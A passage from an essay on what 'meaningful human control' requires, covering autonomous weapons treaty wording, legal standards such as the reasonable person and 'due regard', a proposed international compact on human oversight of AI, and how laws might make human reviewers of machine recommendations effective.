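
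"Elaborate" is stronger than "discuss" because the group now has to produce a text. "Negotiate" would have committed governments to more, but some countries blocked that word, and they can also block a binding protocol in 2028. Until then, the convention places no new duty on anyone who operates or supervises an autonomous weapon.

A treaty can ban some autonomous weapons instead of relying on an operator to supervise them. In August, the ICRC proposed keeping the elements already in the draft and adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would take the hardest moral decisions away from autonomous weapons.

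### An adaptable standard or an empty formula?

The changing adjectives raise the question of whether any of these phrases means much. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof observed that the phrase was popular partly because nobody had settled what it required. She thought this flexibility could still be useful as technology changed, as long as nobody interpreted the phrase in a way that weakened the existing law of war, which would be the "floor".

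DiNapoli also defends a general standard, which is usually compared to the "reasonable person" in negligence law. A court asks what a reasonable person would have done when driving in fog, since no statute lists every precaution a careful driver must take. The answer can change when cars get better brakes. A detailed rule about human control might be out of date within a few years. It might also be met without meaningful control, since an operator who fires whenever a light bulb goes on would satisfy a rule that required approval of each shot.

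Critics reply that governments can agree on a vague phrase because each can interpret it to allow what that government already does. Under Russia's position, every state would decide for itself what form human control takes. A state could then count programming a weapon as control, and no weapon would fail the test. Article 36 saw the same problem in the British minister's 2013 pledge.

The comparison with the reasonable person is a good one, but it depends on case law, which the weapons debate lacks. The reasonable person standard is fairly definite because courts have decided many thousands of cases, with evidence from both sides, and have published their reasons. Hardly any air strikes reach a court. The evidence is usually secret, and the state that carried out the strike often investigates itself.

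"Meaningful" has worked better in data protection law, although it is no more precise there. Within about five years of the guidelines, courts had ruled on cases involving Uber's staff and lenders' use of credit scores, and companies could learn from both. The phrase becomes empty when no independent body applies it to actual cases, so its vagueness is probably not the main problem.

If states won't accept a court, they could at least agree on how to judge specific examples. Delegates discussed realistic scenarios at four workshops UNIDIR held during the September session. Suppose governments had to say whether the operator in Trabucco's example had enough control, given fifteen seconds to answer and a drone that fires if no answer comes. A unanimous no would clarify a phrase like "context-appropriate" more than another year of debate over the wording would, and disagreement would show that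 they hadn't really reached a consensus.

A newer and much broader proposal may face the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He was worried less about weapons than about AI that improves itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

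These topics for an agreement do not yet define control. A government could support the principle while taking control to mean a stop button, a safety team at an AI company or a minister with emergency powers. The independent checks may be the most useful part, since they could make somebody responsible for deciding whether a particular arrangement counts as control.

### Can a law require ethical reasoning?

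A law could require an overseer to reason ethically, as well as requiring the preconditions for doing so, such as training, information and a working override. Courts already review how officials reason. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, public bodies must have "due regard" to equality when they make decisions. In *Brown v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), which concerned an earlier duty that covered only disability, the High Court said that public bodies must have such regard "in substance, with rigour and with an open mind". Judges can't observe an official's thoughts, but they can check the file for evidence that someone considered the people the decision would harm.

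The UN draft's "due regard for ethical considerations" could work similarly if anyone had the power to enforce it. International judges have also assessed military reasoning in the *Galić* case (2003), about the siege of Sarajevo, where a tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Like the broad conception, this standard tests the commander's competence, not whether they reached the one correct answer.

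However, written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be. The caseworker could ask a language model for three hundred words saying that she had carefully weighed the family's hardship, and paste them into the file without reading the hospice letter. A law that required longer explanations might mostly produce more such text. A short note that she wrote before seeing the recommendation would be better evidence, and so would her record of catching errors planted to test her.

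A law could also set conditions that are easier to check. With two hundred files in an eight-hour day, the caseworker has 2.4 minutes for each. If a rule required an average of ten minutes per file, she could handle at most 48, and the office would need more than four times as many caseworkers or would have to send fewer cases to a human. That would be expensive, and some caseworkers would not use the extra time to review the files. But inspectors could enforce the rule, and without something like it, the word "effectively" in Article 14 may not mean much.

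The law can't as easily require overseers to be willing to override the AI. A regulator that interpreted "effectively" in the AI Act strictly might be able to make the office test the overseer's job on ordinary conscientious people. Protection for reasoned overrides would be more secure if legislators wrote it into law.

Military law requires some readiness to disagree. A soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to kill prisoners, and can't escape guilt by saying that a superior gave it. A machine's recommendation shouldn't be a better excuse. But the duty to refuse covers only the plainest cases. An operator who doubts whether a lawful-looking strike is right usually has no such duty, and may have no protection if they hesitate.
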